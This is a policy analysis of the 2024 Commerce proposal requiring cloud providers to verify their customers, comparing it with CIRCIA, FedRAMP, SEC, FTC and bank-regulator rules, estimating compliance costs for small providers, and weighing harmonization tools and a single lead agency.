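Customer verification would add another set of federal rules for cloud providers, but it would duplicate little of what the existing rules do. Commerce would join the agencies that already deal with these providers, with its own definition of a cloud provider and its own recordkeeping requirements. The other agencies mostly examine how well a provider protects its systems and rarely ask who is renting them. The claim that verification would worsen fragmentation is therefore much stronger as an argument about the total burden on small providers than about duplicated work.

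The 2024 Commerce proposal is dormant, but it is the most detailed federal draft for testing the claim. It drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Comments from companies and trade groups deserve somewhat less weight because they or their members would pay for compliance.

### How verification compares with the existing regimes

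| Regime | What it examines | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Who receives the information | How it is protected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security of services that hold federal data | Providers selling to federal agencies | Certification, quarterly reports, incidents | FedRAMP and agency customers | Incident reports are confidential | Loss of certification |
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Serious attacks on the provider | Large companies in critical infrastructure, and some small ones | A covered incident or ransom payment | CISA, then other agencies | Limits on public release, lawsuits and use by regulators | Subpoena; possible loss of federal contracts |
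| SEC disclosure | Effect of cyber risk on investors | Publicly traded companies | A material incident; the annual report | The public | None | Civil penalties |
| FTC | Whether security is reasonable and honestly described | Nearly every provider | An investigation, often after a breach | FTC | Complaints and orders are public | A long consent order; fines for breaking it |
| Bank regulators | Services performed for banks | Providers with bank customers | An examination; a disruption of four hours or more | Regulators and client banks | Examination reports are confidential | Supervisory orders |
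| Customer verification (2024 proposal) | Who the customer is and who owns it | American IaaS sellers and resellers of any size | A new account; yearly certification; AI training by a foreign customer | Provider keeps the identity records; Commerce gets certifications and AI reports | Provider must restrict access; no special protection at Commerce | Fines; prison for wilful violations |

A provider that broke the customer verification rules could face a civil fine of up to $250,000 per violation (more after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A provider could therefore be fined for failing to check a customer, while CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report an attack.

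### Would providers do the same work twice?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its proposal "does not duplicate or conflict with any Federal rules", but gave no analysis. The law required BIS to identify rules that might duplicate, overlap or conflict with the proposal, and its statement did not mention overlap.

Customer verification would overlap most with sanctions and export screening. If a Turkish games studio rents servers, for example, the provider already has to check whether the studio's owners are under sanctions. The provider could collect ownership information once for both sanctions screening and customer verification, but it would have to apply each rule's test separately.

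Even BIS alone would have two sets of rules, because the verification rules would be separate from the export control regulations, as Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains. A company with data centres in the US and abroad could have to investigate the same Chinese-owned customer under both.

Some of the paperwork would also repeat information from security reviews. Providers would have to list the tools they use to detect malicious activity on the certification form, and a FedRAMP-certified provider has probably described many of them already. Most of the other information on the form, such as the number of customers and the names of foreign resellers, would be new.

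The proposal's broad definition of IaaS would also cause problems. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, worried that it could cover virtual private networks and blogging platforms. BSA, a software trade group, asked Commerce to exclude platform and software services explicitly. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule uses NIST's definition of cloud computing, so a company would have to work out its status separately for each agency.

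### An attack launched from rented machines

Suppose a foreign customer rents servers and uses them to break into a large hospital. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, only the hospital would normally report to CISA. Under the verification proposal, the provider would already hold the customer's verified name and payment details. If the customer had come through a careless foreign reseller, the provider might also have to report the abuse to the authorities.

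The hospital knows what the intruder did, and the provider knows who paid for the servers, so the hospital's incident report and the provider's abuse report would overlap little. They would overlap more if the customer had also broken out of the rented machines and read other customers' files, because the provider would then have its own incident to report to CISA.

It would be harder to connect the facts about an attack with the customer's identity. CISA might have the attacking server's IP address, while the customer's name stayed with the provider until an investigator obtained it through legal process. BIS wants the records to help law enforcement, but its proposal sets no procedure for Commerce and CISA to match what they know about the same attack.

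The name on record could also belong to someone other than the attacker. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, as finding that most malicious actors work through at least one intermediary. Some hijack the rented machines of legitimate customers. In those cases the identity record would still be useful, but it would lead investigators to another victim.

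Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that small providers already have a reason not to look hard for abuse, because finding it can create legal and reputational problems. Another reporting duty could make them more reluctant to look.

### A report to Commerce without CIRCIA's protections

The AI part of the proposal creates a more serious problem. A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer training one of the covered models. The report would include the customer's identifying details, the amount of computing, the type of chips, and any security breaches in the past four years that had exposed a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or its source code.

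If such a breach happened on the provider's own systems, the provider might already have reported it to CISA. Describing it again to Commerce could weaken CIRCIA's protection, which covers facts that regulators learned solely from the CISA report.

The proposal also lacks CIRCIA's limits on public-records requests and lawsuits, although general exemptions for trade secrets and personal information would probably keep much of a report private. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to write as little as possible to both agencies.

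The reports might not be lawful. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, argued that they would force many providers to break the Stored Communications Act. That act generally requires a government body to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can compel a provider to hand over a customer's name, address and payment details. The group thinks the emergency powers behind the proposal are too general to override a specific law. If it is right, a provider couldn't obey both the proposed rule and the act. The rule never took effect, so no court has had to decide.

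The same comment acknowledges that the act doesn't prevent providers from collecting and keeping the details themselves. A revived rule that required only identity checks, without the AI reports, would therefore avoid most of this conflict.

Customer verification could still conflict with foreign law, and a provider with European customers would have to deal with those conflicts. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers the two-year retention period inconsistent with European rules on deleting unneeded personal data. SIIA (2024), another software trade group, thought the proposal would undermine the government's work on privacy and international data transfers.

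### When an intruder steals the identity records

If an intruder copied the identity records of 40,000 foreign customers from a large, publicly traded provider, the provider would probably have to report the theft to CISA under the proposed CIRCIA rule and decide whether it was material to investors. State or foreign laws might require the provider to notify the people affected, and the FTC could investigate whether it had reasonably protected the records. The verification proposal doesn't require a separate breach notice to Commerce, but it would create a new store of data whose theft could have all of these consequences.

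Privacy groups took this risk seriously. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large collections of customer data would attract hackers and government demands. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected mainly to the risk to consumers. A stolen passport takes much longer to replace than a stolen password.

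The damage would depend on what the provider kept. The draft allows "a copy or description" of each document it relied on, so a provider could record that it had checked a passport and then discard the scan. Many would probably keep the scan anyway, to prove to auditors that they had checked.

Americans' documents could end up in the store too. BIS said providers wouldn't have to verify Americans, but its draft regulation requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be one. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects providers to ask for passports or green cards, since foreign visitors can get driver's licences. The group may be overstating the problem, because the proposal counts anyone located in the United States, including foreign visitors, as a US person. But a provider worried about large fines might still ask everyone for a passport. The group wants Commerce to require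 providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly after the check.

The proposal is also in some tension with the FTC's approach to data retention. The FTC ordered Blackbaud to delete data the company no longer needed, while the proposal would make providers keep records for at least two years after an account closes. A provider could satisfy both by deleting each record when the two years are up.

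### What the proposal would cost

BIS estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would cover.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies potentially affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Work per account | 20 minutes, or $39 | 20 minutes, or $39 |
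| Designing the identification programme | 80 hours, or $9,440 | 80 hours, or $9,440 |
| Updates to the programme each year | 1 | 3 |

The low figure covers a core group of providers. The high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although BIS thought most of them didn't resell IaaS. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that BIS had picked the wrong industry and that the census category for hosting and data processing, with more than 17,000 entities, was a better match. BIS's high estimate is about $93,000 per company, or roughly $1.6 billion a year for 17,000 companies. But many companies in that category probably don't rent out IaaS, so the true number of providers is likely well below 17,000.

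BIS also counted only the time of managers and lawyers. Leaving out engineering is hard to defend, because a provider that now asks for an email address and a credit card would need to rebuild its sign-up process and probably hire an identity-checking company. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that this would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and could cost more than $1 million. That is a single estimate from an unnamed company opposed to the rule.

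The coalition's comparison with banks is less convincing. The coalition cites a survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, but checking a company that wants to move millions of dollars is presumably much harder than checking someone who wants one cheap server. Voci told Commerce not to compare cloud providers with banks when judging whether identity checks work, but then cited banks' large compliance teams to warn about cost.

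BIS said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits, so its analysis can't show whether they would justify even the lowest cost estimate.

### Do small providers pay more?

Small providers would pay more per customer than large ones, even on BIS's own figures. Using the lower estimates, a company with no foreign resellers would spend about $8,100 a year learning the rule, designing and updating its programme, and certifying it, however many accounts it opened. Each check would cost another $39. The total comes to about $120 per new account for a company that checks 100 a year, $47 for one that checks 1,000, and $39 for one that checks 100,000.

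Engineering costs would widen the gap. A $1 million set-up cost spread over ten years would add $1,000 per account for the company that checks 100 accounts a year, and $100 for the one that checks 1,000. A host that charges $10 a month for a server could not easily recover $1,000 from a new customer.

Small providers would also have more trouble knowing whether they had done enough. Commerce could reject a programme that met every specific requirement if it didn't deal adequately with the provider's particular risks, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. A large provider can pay lawyers to judge this, while a small one might collect all the customer information it can.

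The exemption for providers that deter abuse might not help them much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought qualifying could be more work than the identity checks, and noted that Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology preferred the exemption to identity checks but said it needed clear minimum standards, time to set up a programme and a fair process for revocation (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024).

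BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could use them to reach everyone else. This worry is reasonable, since a hacker needs only one provider that doesn't verify its customers. Voci proposed requirements that vary with a company's size and risk, which would cost small hosts less without exempting them entirely.

Large providers objected too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said the rule could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure systems of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The technology and communications trade association CCIA (2024) said the cost would interfere with companies' existing efforts to stop abuse. AWS could afford the checks far more easily than a small host, but losing foreign customers could hurt both.

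### Does verification close a gap?

Verification would give investigators information that none of the five main regimes requires providers to collect. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identification requirement "an important step to addressing a pressing national security risk", despite its limitations.

The presidential advisory committee disagreed. In the passage quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, it concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. It also expected the trade in stolen identities to grow to meet the demand. But the committee said nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its conclusion is an expert judgement. Supporters have no such studies to cite either.

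The critics' argument is strongest for state-backed groups, which can easily buy a convincing identity. It is weaker for careless criminals, and it doesn't show that the records would be useless after an attack. Records under a false name can still help investigators if the same payment details appear on several accounts.

Adding Commerce would increase the number of agencies involved. Whether that made fragmentation worse in GAO's sense would depend on how many attackers the checks caught or deterred, which nobody has measured.

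### Would a threshold for large AI computing change the answer?

A rule limited to very large purchases of AI computing would remove most of the burden on small hosts. Suppose it applied only to customers renting at least 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, such a customer would pay $1,500 an hour, so even a $4,500 review, the top of the range in the bank survey, would equal only three hours' rent.

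It would also be easier to apply, because providers know how many chips they are renting out even when they can't see what a customer is running. The hypothetical thirty-employee company that rents AI chips to start-ups would have to check customers only for unusually large sales.

Such a rule would miss hackers who rent ordinary servers. A customer could also evade it by renting 300 chips from each of three providers, since none of them would see the total. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allied countries adopted similar rules, presumably because customers could otherwise rent abroad.

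The narrower rule would also overlap more with existing law. It would cover many of the large foreign AI customers that the export rule already leads data centre operators to investigate, so the same bureau could question a company about the same customer under two sets of regulations. If the rule again required providers to send customers' details to Commerce, it would revive the conflict with the Stored Communications Act unless Congress wrote an exception.

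## Could harmonization reduce the burden?

Harmonization means making the definitions, deadlines, forms or standards of several rules agree. It could spare a cloud provider some repeated reports and security reviews, but many of its duties would remain because they inform different readers. The government has recommended or promised harmonization more often than it has changed its rules.

### Six tools, from weakest to strongest

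| Tool | Who can adopt it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Each agency, by amending its own rules | Deadlines, forms and the number of reports |
| A common form | Each agency, for its own reports | Separate filings, deadlines and thresholds |
| One portal | An agency willing to run it, and those willing to receive reports through it | Each agency's power to ask for different facts |
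| Reciprocity | Agencies that agree to it, where the law allows | Duties to anyone outside the agreement |
| A common baseline of security controls | Agencies that set security standards | Extra rules for particular industries; public disclosure |
| A law requiring agencies to conform | Congress | Foreign rules, and state rules unless Congress overrides them |

Shared definitions would let a provider decide once whether an incident is reportable, but they work only where agencies want to know about the same events. A faulty update that stops payments matters to a bank as much as an attack does, but CISA is looking for attackers. If the rules for notifying banks and for reporting to CISA shared a definition, either banks would lose useful notices or CISA would get reports it doesn't need.

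A common form reduces the writing companies have to do. In the electricity industry, for example, companies can report under the grid's cybersecurity standard on a form the Department of Energy already uses, according to Ampyx Cyber. But the two sets of rules still have different thresholds, so a company must decide separately whether each one requires a report.

A portal could send an incident report to several agencies at once. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents. Only three of 22 agencies accepted another agency's form. If the agencies kept their separate questions, a portal would only move the 13 forms to one website.

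Reciprocity means that one agency accepts a report or assessment made for another. It is the weakest of the six tools that can remove a task altogether. FedRAMP, for example, presumes that a completed security review is adequate. A common baseline would go further by giving agencies the same minimum safeguards to check, which would help a contractor that now sends similar security plans to several agencies.

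All of these tools depend on agencies choosing to take part, unless Congress requires them to. Even then, a single document couldn't serve both CISA and investors, because reports to CISA need to be confidential and disclosures to investors need to be public.

### When another report counts under CIRCIA

CIRCIA contains a reciprocity provision. Under the U.S. Code, a covered entity can skip a report to CISA if all three of these conditions hold:

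- a law, regulation or contract requires it to report substantially similar information to another federal agency;
- it must make that report within a substantially similar time;
- CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing reports.

Supplemental reports must meet the same conditions, so a provider whose first report qualified might still have to update CISA directly. CISA can also contact the provider with questions.

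No such agreement appears to exist yet. In its 2024 proposal, CISA said it would work to finish "CIRCIA Agreements" before the final rule takes effect, where practicable. It will list them on its website once the final rule is out, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. CISA may also sign other information-sharing agreements that don't trigger the exception, so a company isn't necessarily excused just because two agencies exchange reports.

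The exception excuses a company only from reporting to CISA. FedRAMP and the bank regulators can keep requiring their own reports, because CIRCIA leaves other agencies' powers over cybersecurity intact.

CISA will receive many of those reports anyway. Once the final rule takes effect, another section of the U.S. Code will require any federal agency that receives an incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. In the hypothetical attack of 7 December 2026, which hit a provider with two federal agencies and thirty banks as customers, CISA could have the provider's first FedRAMP report by Tuesday afternoon. Without an agreement, the provider would still have to file its own report with CISA by Thursday.

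Some existing or proposed reports would fit the exception better than others:

| Report | Similar information? | Similar time? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP incident report | Possibly | Probably; it is due sooner | Covers only incidents affecting federal customers' data |
| Proposed contractor report on sensitive information | Possibly | Yes, 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| Credit union's report to its regulator | Partly | Yes, 72 hours | Less detail; no separate report of ransom payments |
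| Form 8-K | No | Often much later | Public, with few technical details |

NAFCU, a credit union trade group, told CISA that the credit union regulator's definition of a reportable incident closely matched CIRCIA's. But the regulator wants an early alert, while CISA proposed to collect more forensic detail and later updates. NAFCU thought this difference could make the exception hard to use.

A provider might also lose some legal protection by using the exception. CIRCIA's limits on public-records requests and lawsuits apply to reports submitted to CISA. It is less clear that they would protect a report submitted only to another agency.

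In the hypothetical attack, harmonization would reduce the provider's reporting only modestly, from 18 rounds to 16, if CISA and the two agencies accepted the FedRAMP reports in place of their own. Changing one demanding rule may reduce paperwork during an attack more than merging several would. For example, requiring FedRAMP updates once a day instead of every six hours would remove nine rounds, though the agencies might object because an intruder has just copied their records.

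### Why a public SEC filing is hard to fit

The Form 8-K fails the timing test because its deadline is counted from when the company decides that an attack is material. In the earlier example of a provider that found an intruder on 2 November 2026, the filing would come almost two weeks after the report to CISA.

The reports also differ in content, since CISA wants technical details of the attack and the SEC wants its effect on the business. If the SEC asked for everything CISA needs, companies would have to publish details that other criminals could use. The shorter SEC filing, however, would give CISA too little information to warn other companies.

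The agencies could still coordinate their timing. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who criticized the disclosure rule, wrote that getting the Attorney General to approve a disclosure delay within four days would be "quite a feat". She also objected that the SEC had dismissed most conflicts with other laws by assuming its rule took precedence. A modest improvement would be to let a company's report to CISA also serve as its request for a delay. The Attorney General would still decide, but the company would have one less application to write during an attack.

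### What became of the 2023 recommendations

The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 report counted 52 reporting requirements, made eight recommendations and proposed three changes to the law, according to Hinchman's (2024) testimony for GAO. The department wanted agencies to adopt a model definition of a reportable incident and a model deadline, which Skadden describes as 72 hours after a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. TechTarget's *DHS Tackles Cyber Incident Reporting Inconsistencies With Report to Congress* reports two other recommendations, a model form and a single web portal.

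The report drew on the work of the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of agencies that Congress created in CIRCIA to harmonize reporting. Congress gave the council no power to change anyone's rules.

Agencies have adopted some of the ideas. CISA said it had used the model definition and form in its 2024 proposal as far as practicable, and the June 2026 contractor proposal sets a 72-hour reporting deadline to match CIRCIA. But in 2026 FedRAMP chose a different definition and deadlines as short as 15 minutes.

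GAO found that, as of May 2026, the department had not reported what it had done about the eight recommendations. A voluntary forum where regulators discussed cybersecurity had been inactive since late 2024. The department was also supposed to produce a wider harmonization plan by April 2025, but the administration paused that work while it reviewed the presidential memorandum requiring the plan. The review was still under way in June 2026.

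The Office of the National Cyber Director, which leads the government's harmonization work, did not answer GAO's questions or comment on its draft. The office may have made progress in private, but companies can't plan for unannounced changes.

### The bill for a harmonization committee

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, introduced the *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025* on 22 May 2025. The bill would create a Harmonization Committee chaired by the National Cyber Director. The committee would include the heads of the agencies that issue or enforce cybersecurity requirements, among them independent regulators such as the SEC.

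The committee would have a year to write a framework that sets common minimum requirements for all industries and gives agencies a way to accept each other's findings. Agencies could keep extra requirements for industry-specific risks that the minimum didn't adequately cover.

Three to five agencies would then test the framework on three to six existing requirements. At least two of those requirements would have to overlap, meaning that they apply to the same company and cover similar subjects. Participating agencies could waive their usual rules for companies that followed the framework instead. Participation would be voluntary for both agencies and companies.

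Outside the pilot, an agency would normally have to consult the committee before issuing or changing a cybersecurity requirement, but it would not have to follow the committee's advice. OMB would eventually issue guidance meant to make all agencies' requirements consistent with the framework, but the bill gives no agency new powers beyond the pilot's waivers. The bill therefore does not legally require agencies to conform, which would be the strongest tool.

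Results would also take years. If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027 and everyone used the full time allowed, the framework would arrive in January 2028 and the pilot would start that spring. Even if the pilot lasted only a year, OMB could wait until spring 2030 to issue its guidance.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the bill (*Committee Passes Peters and Lankford Bipartisan Bill to Harmonize Federal Cybersecurity Regulations*). Peters reported it to the full Senate on 2 December 2024, about a month before that Congress ended (U.S. Senate, *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act*, 2024). The current bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1875 (119th) Bill Overview*, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though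 senators could introduce it again.

### The 2026 strategy and Cairncross's promise

In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the White House promises to streamline cyber regulations and align regulators better with industry, and says cyber defence should not become a "costly checklist". The document is four pages long, compared with 35 for the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, according to The Record's *New White House cyber strategy pledges to ease regulations*. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it lacked even a basic plan for achieving its goals.

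That month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross named CIRCIA and the SEC's disclosure rule as regulations that needed attention, and said the government was working to make the SEC rule practical for industry. In late September, days before CISA sent its final CIRCIA rule to the White House, he said "a lot of attention" had gone into making that rule fit existing requirements, Federal News Network reported.

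Little public evidence is available to test that statement:

| Evidence that would support the promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text of the final CIRCIA rule | Not public |
| A list of existing reports that qualify for the exception | CISA named none in its 2024 proposal |
| Signed agreements with other agencies | None appears to be public |
| Progress on the 2023 recommendations | No status report as of May 2026 |
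| A plan for carrying out the 2026 strategy | None released as of July 2026 |

Cairncross may well know what is in the final rule. But at the June town halls, CISA did not commit to revisiting what counts as "substantially similar", and Fein and colleagues expected that any significant harmonization could be limited.

His statement could also prove true without saving companies much work, because a final rule might use other agencies' definitions and still require a separate report in every case. A better test will be how many agreements CISA has signed by the time reporting becomes mandatory, and whether any of them covers a report that cloud providers already make.

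### One customer record for several rules

The new strategy drops the 2023 strategy's call for cloud providers to know their customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing “President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America”* (2026). But a strategy doesn't revoke an executive order, so Commerce could still revive its customer verification proposal under Trump's 2021 order. If it did, it could avoid some of the duplication from the start.

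The Commerce Department could begin by harmonizing the definition of IaaS. CISA's proposed rule relies on NIST's definition of cloud computing. NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are both part of Commerce, so BIS could interpret IaaS as NIST does without another agency's agreement. That would probably exclude proxy services, which hackers can use to hide their location. BIS would have to decide whether a simpler rule justified leaving out those services.

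A provider could also keep one identity record for sanctions, export controls and verification. It would list the customer's verified name, its headquarters, its ultimate parent and the size of each owner's stake. Suppose a company in Singapore belongs 60% to a parent in Shanghai, 30% to its founder and 10% to an investor under US sanctions. The same record would give three answers:

- Sanctions on the investor don't automatically extend to the company, because the sanctioned stake is below 50%.
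- Under the November 2026 chip rule, the company's use of advanced chips abroad counts towards the threshold, because its ultimate parent is in China.
- Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to verify the founder, who owns more than 25%, and find out which individuals stand behind the parent.

A provider can build such a record without waiting for the government. Agencies could help by publishing a common form and confirming that completing it satisfies the information-gathering part of each rule. The provider would still have to apply each rule's test separately.

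A single record for all the rules would need to be as detailed as the most demanding rule requires. Because sanctioned owners' stakes are added together, a provider might need to record stakes far below 25%. That would mean more work for a small host that now only compares names with the sanctions lists, and more personal information for an intruder to steal.

BIS could also accept existing audits. A FedRAMP assessment might help show that a provider detects malicious activity well enough to earn the proposed exemption for deterring abuse, but it wouldn't show that the provider knows who its customers are. The hypothetical thirty-employee company that rents AI chips to start-ups wouldn't benefit, because it has no FedRAMP certification.

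Across all these rules, some duties could merge much more easily than others:

| Duties | Could they merge? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to CISA, FedRAMP and federal customers about stolen federal data | Largely | Faster notice to the agencies affected |
| Security plans and audits for several agencies | Largely | Extra protection for more sensitive data |
| Collecting ownership details for sanctions, export and verification rules | Yes | A separate test and decision under each rule |
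| FedRAMP paperwork and the proposed yearly certification to Commerce | In small part | Figures on failed identity checks; details of foreign resellers |
| A notice to banks and a report to CISA | No | Banks need to know when service will return |
| A Form 8-K and a confidential incident report | No | Investors need a public document |
| A customer's identity record and an incident report | No | One identifies a customer; the other describes an attack |

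### A weaker standard or an extra layer

Agencies that harmonize their rules may settle on the weakest one. This has arguably already happened with the proposed rule on contractors' sensitive information. The first draft set a reporting deadline of eight hours and the second adopted CIRCIA's 72, so an agency might learn of a theft almost three days later than under the first draft. Any other agency that copies CIRCIA's deadline will also have a fairly slow one.

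Eight hours may still not be the right deadline. The earlier draft also covered suspected incidents, so it might have produced many false alarms. A deadline should depend on what the recipient needs to do. An agency that must change stolen passwords needs to hear quickly, while CISA can study an attacker's methods over several days. The two could use the same form and definitions but keep different deadlines.

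The Senate bill deals with the problem by treating common requirements as a minimum and allowing additions for particular industries. This protects stronger standards, but it also gives each agency a way to keep the rules it already has. The committee could only advise an agency to drop those rules.

Harmonization can also add a reporting requirement without removing one, and CIRCIA may do this. Congress wanted reporting to become more consistent, but a covered provider will owe CISA an additional report as soon as the duty begins, unless an agreement excuses it. Congress could have delayed the new duty for companies that already report similar facts to another agency until CISA and that agency had decided which report to keep. The delay would have pressed both agencies to agree, but if the other agency had held out, CISA could have gone without direct reports from those companies for years.

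Agencies need to know what they use each report for before they can decide which one to drop. Healey argues that harmonization will keep failing until governments work this out, because a report's deadline and contents should depend on the decisions it supports. If an agency can't name a decision that depends on its own report, it should accept another agency's report instead.

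## Would a single lead agency help?

Putting one agency in charge of every cloud rule could remove three of a large provider's eight main federal duties, but only Congress could do it. A president can appoint a coordinator or choose which department runs customer verification without a new law, but those steps would change much less for the provider.

People who call for a lead agency may have any of four arrangements in mind:

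- one agency takes over all the federal rules for cloud providers;
- one agency leads on customer verification, and the other regimes stay where they are;
- one office coordinates the agencies but can't give them orders, which is roughly the job of the Office of the National Cyber Director today;
- one agency receives incident reports and passes them on to the others.

### How many duties would remain?

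If the CIRCIA rule took effect and Commerce revived its 2024 verification proposal, a large, publicly traded provider whose customers include federal agencies, banks and foreign businesses would have eight duties. It would have to meet three security standards (FedRAMP's, the FTC's and the bank examiners'), file two kinds of incident report (to FedRAMP and CISA), disclose material incidents to investors, warn banks about disruptions, and check its customers.

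A cloud provider must apply five definitions to decide when to report or disclose an incident or check a customer: FedRAMP's reportable incident, CISA's covered incident, the SEC's material incident, the bank regulators' four-hour disruption, and Commerce's foreign customer. It also routinely sends information to seven recipients: FedRAMP, its agency customers, CISA, investors, bank examiners, client banks and Commerce.

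| Arrangement | Duties | Definitions | Recipients | Who could create it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead agency | 8 | 5 | 7 | – |
| One agency takes over all cloud rules | 5 | 4 | 3 | Congress |
| One agency leads on customer verification | 8 | 5 | 7 | The president |
| One office coordinates | 7 or 8 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | The president |
| One agency receives reports and passes them on | 7 | 5 | 5 | Mostly the president |

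A full takeover by the lead agency would leave the fewest standards and reports, because one security standard could replace three and one incident report could replace two. The disclosure to investors, the notice to banks and the customer checks would remain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that Congress would remove cloud security entirely from the FTC and the bank regulators, when Congress might well let the FTC keep its power over false advertising.

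A lead agency for customer verification wouldn't change the count, because the provider would have only one verification rule anyway. It could still simplify the ownership checks that providers make under sanctions, export controls and the Justice Department's data rule. The table doesn't include those checks.

A coordinator would reduce the provider's work only if the agencies cooperated. If it persuaded FedRAMP and CISA to share a definition, and CISA to accept FedRAMP's reports, the provider would have one fewer duty, one fewer definition and one fewer recipient.

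If CISA received all the incident reports, the provider could file once and let CISA notify FedRAMP and the affected agencies. The provider would still have to check two definitions. CISA would also have to share reports faster than CIRCIA requires. The act gives it 24 hours, while a provider with a Class C certification has one hour to tell its agency customers about a serious incident. Automatic forwarding could solve this problem. FedRAMP sets its own reporting procedures, so the president could probably direct it to accept reports filed with CISA.

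### Why Congress divides authority

Congress often involves several agencies in one subject. The average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, avoid calling such arrangements "redundant", because agencies that share a subject often do different things. They distinguish four types, all of which exist in cloud regulation:

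| Type of shared authority | Cloud example |
|---|---|
| Agencies have essentially the same function | The SEC and the FTC can both act against a false statement about security, though they protect different people |
| Each agency covers a different sector, product or territory | The three bank regulators supervise different banks |
| Agencies with different missions must cooperate | CISA studies an attack, while Commerce's rule would make the provider record who rented the servers |
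| Every agency must agree before something can happen | A service normally needs both FedRAMP's certification and the buying agency's authorization |

Merging agencies saves the most work where they do the same job. It would save little after an attack from rented servers, because investigating the attack and checking the customer are different jobs, and both would still have to be done.

Freeman and Rossi give several reasons why Congress divides authority among agencies. Lawmakers may want several kinds of expertise, or they may compromise by splitting a decision between two agencies with different priorities. Members of congressional committees gain influence when agencies they oversee get new powers. Sometimes the division is accidental, because successive Congresses add new laws to old ones.

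Much of cloud regulation seems accidental. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, so it can't have chosen how the FTC and bank regulators would share responsibility for AWS. This makes the current division easier to criticize, but it may be no easier to change, because the committees, agencies and companies that benefit from an arrangement tend to defend it however it came about.

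### When a second agency is worth having

A second agency can catch problems the first one misses. Martin Landau defended duplication in government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may still find a fault if the drilling regulator enforces its safety rules poorly.

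If two agencies each miss one violation in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one violation in 25 escapes both. If they always miss the same violations, the second agency adds no protection. Landau's argument therefore works best when the agencies look for the same fault but don't share staff, information or political priorities.

The agencies that regulate cloud providers back each other up less than their number suggests. The SEC and the FTC partly do so, because a false description of security can mislead both investors and customers. But if bank examiners overlook a weakness in how AWS recovers from an outage, the SEC is unlikely to find it, and the FTC doesn't routinely inspect AWS. Merging regimes that cover different problems would lose little protection, but it would also remove little duplicate work.

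Sending every incident report to CISA alone would create a new risk, because other agencies would no longer receive reports directly. A funding lapse forced CISA to postpone its town halls in early 2026. That September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. If another lapse slowed CISA down, other agencies might learn too late that an intruder had their data. Automatically sending them copies of the reports would prevent most of this harm.

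By contrast, Jacob Gersen argued in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) that overlapping powers can lead agencies to compete productively, according to Freeman and Rossi's summary. Competition may help when two agencies investigate the same kind of deception. It helps less with incident reports, because the provider does most of the work of filling out a second form and the agency requesting it has little reason to stop asking.

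Gersen's title also names the opposite problem, underlap, in which an issue falls outside every agency's authority. Identifying the people who rent servers is nearly such an issue. A lead agency for customer verification could fill this gap without taking powers from the SEC, the FTC or the bank regulators.

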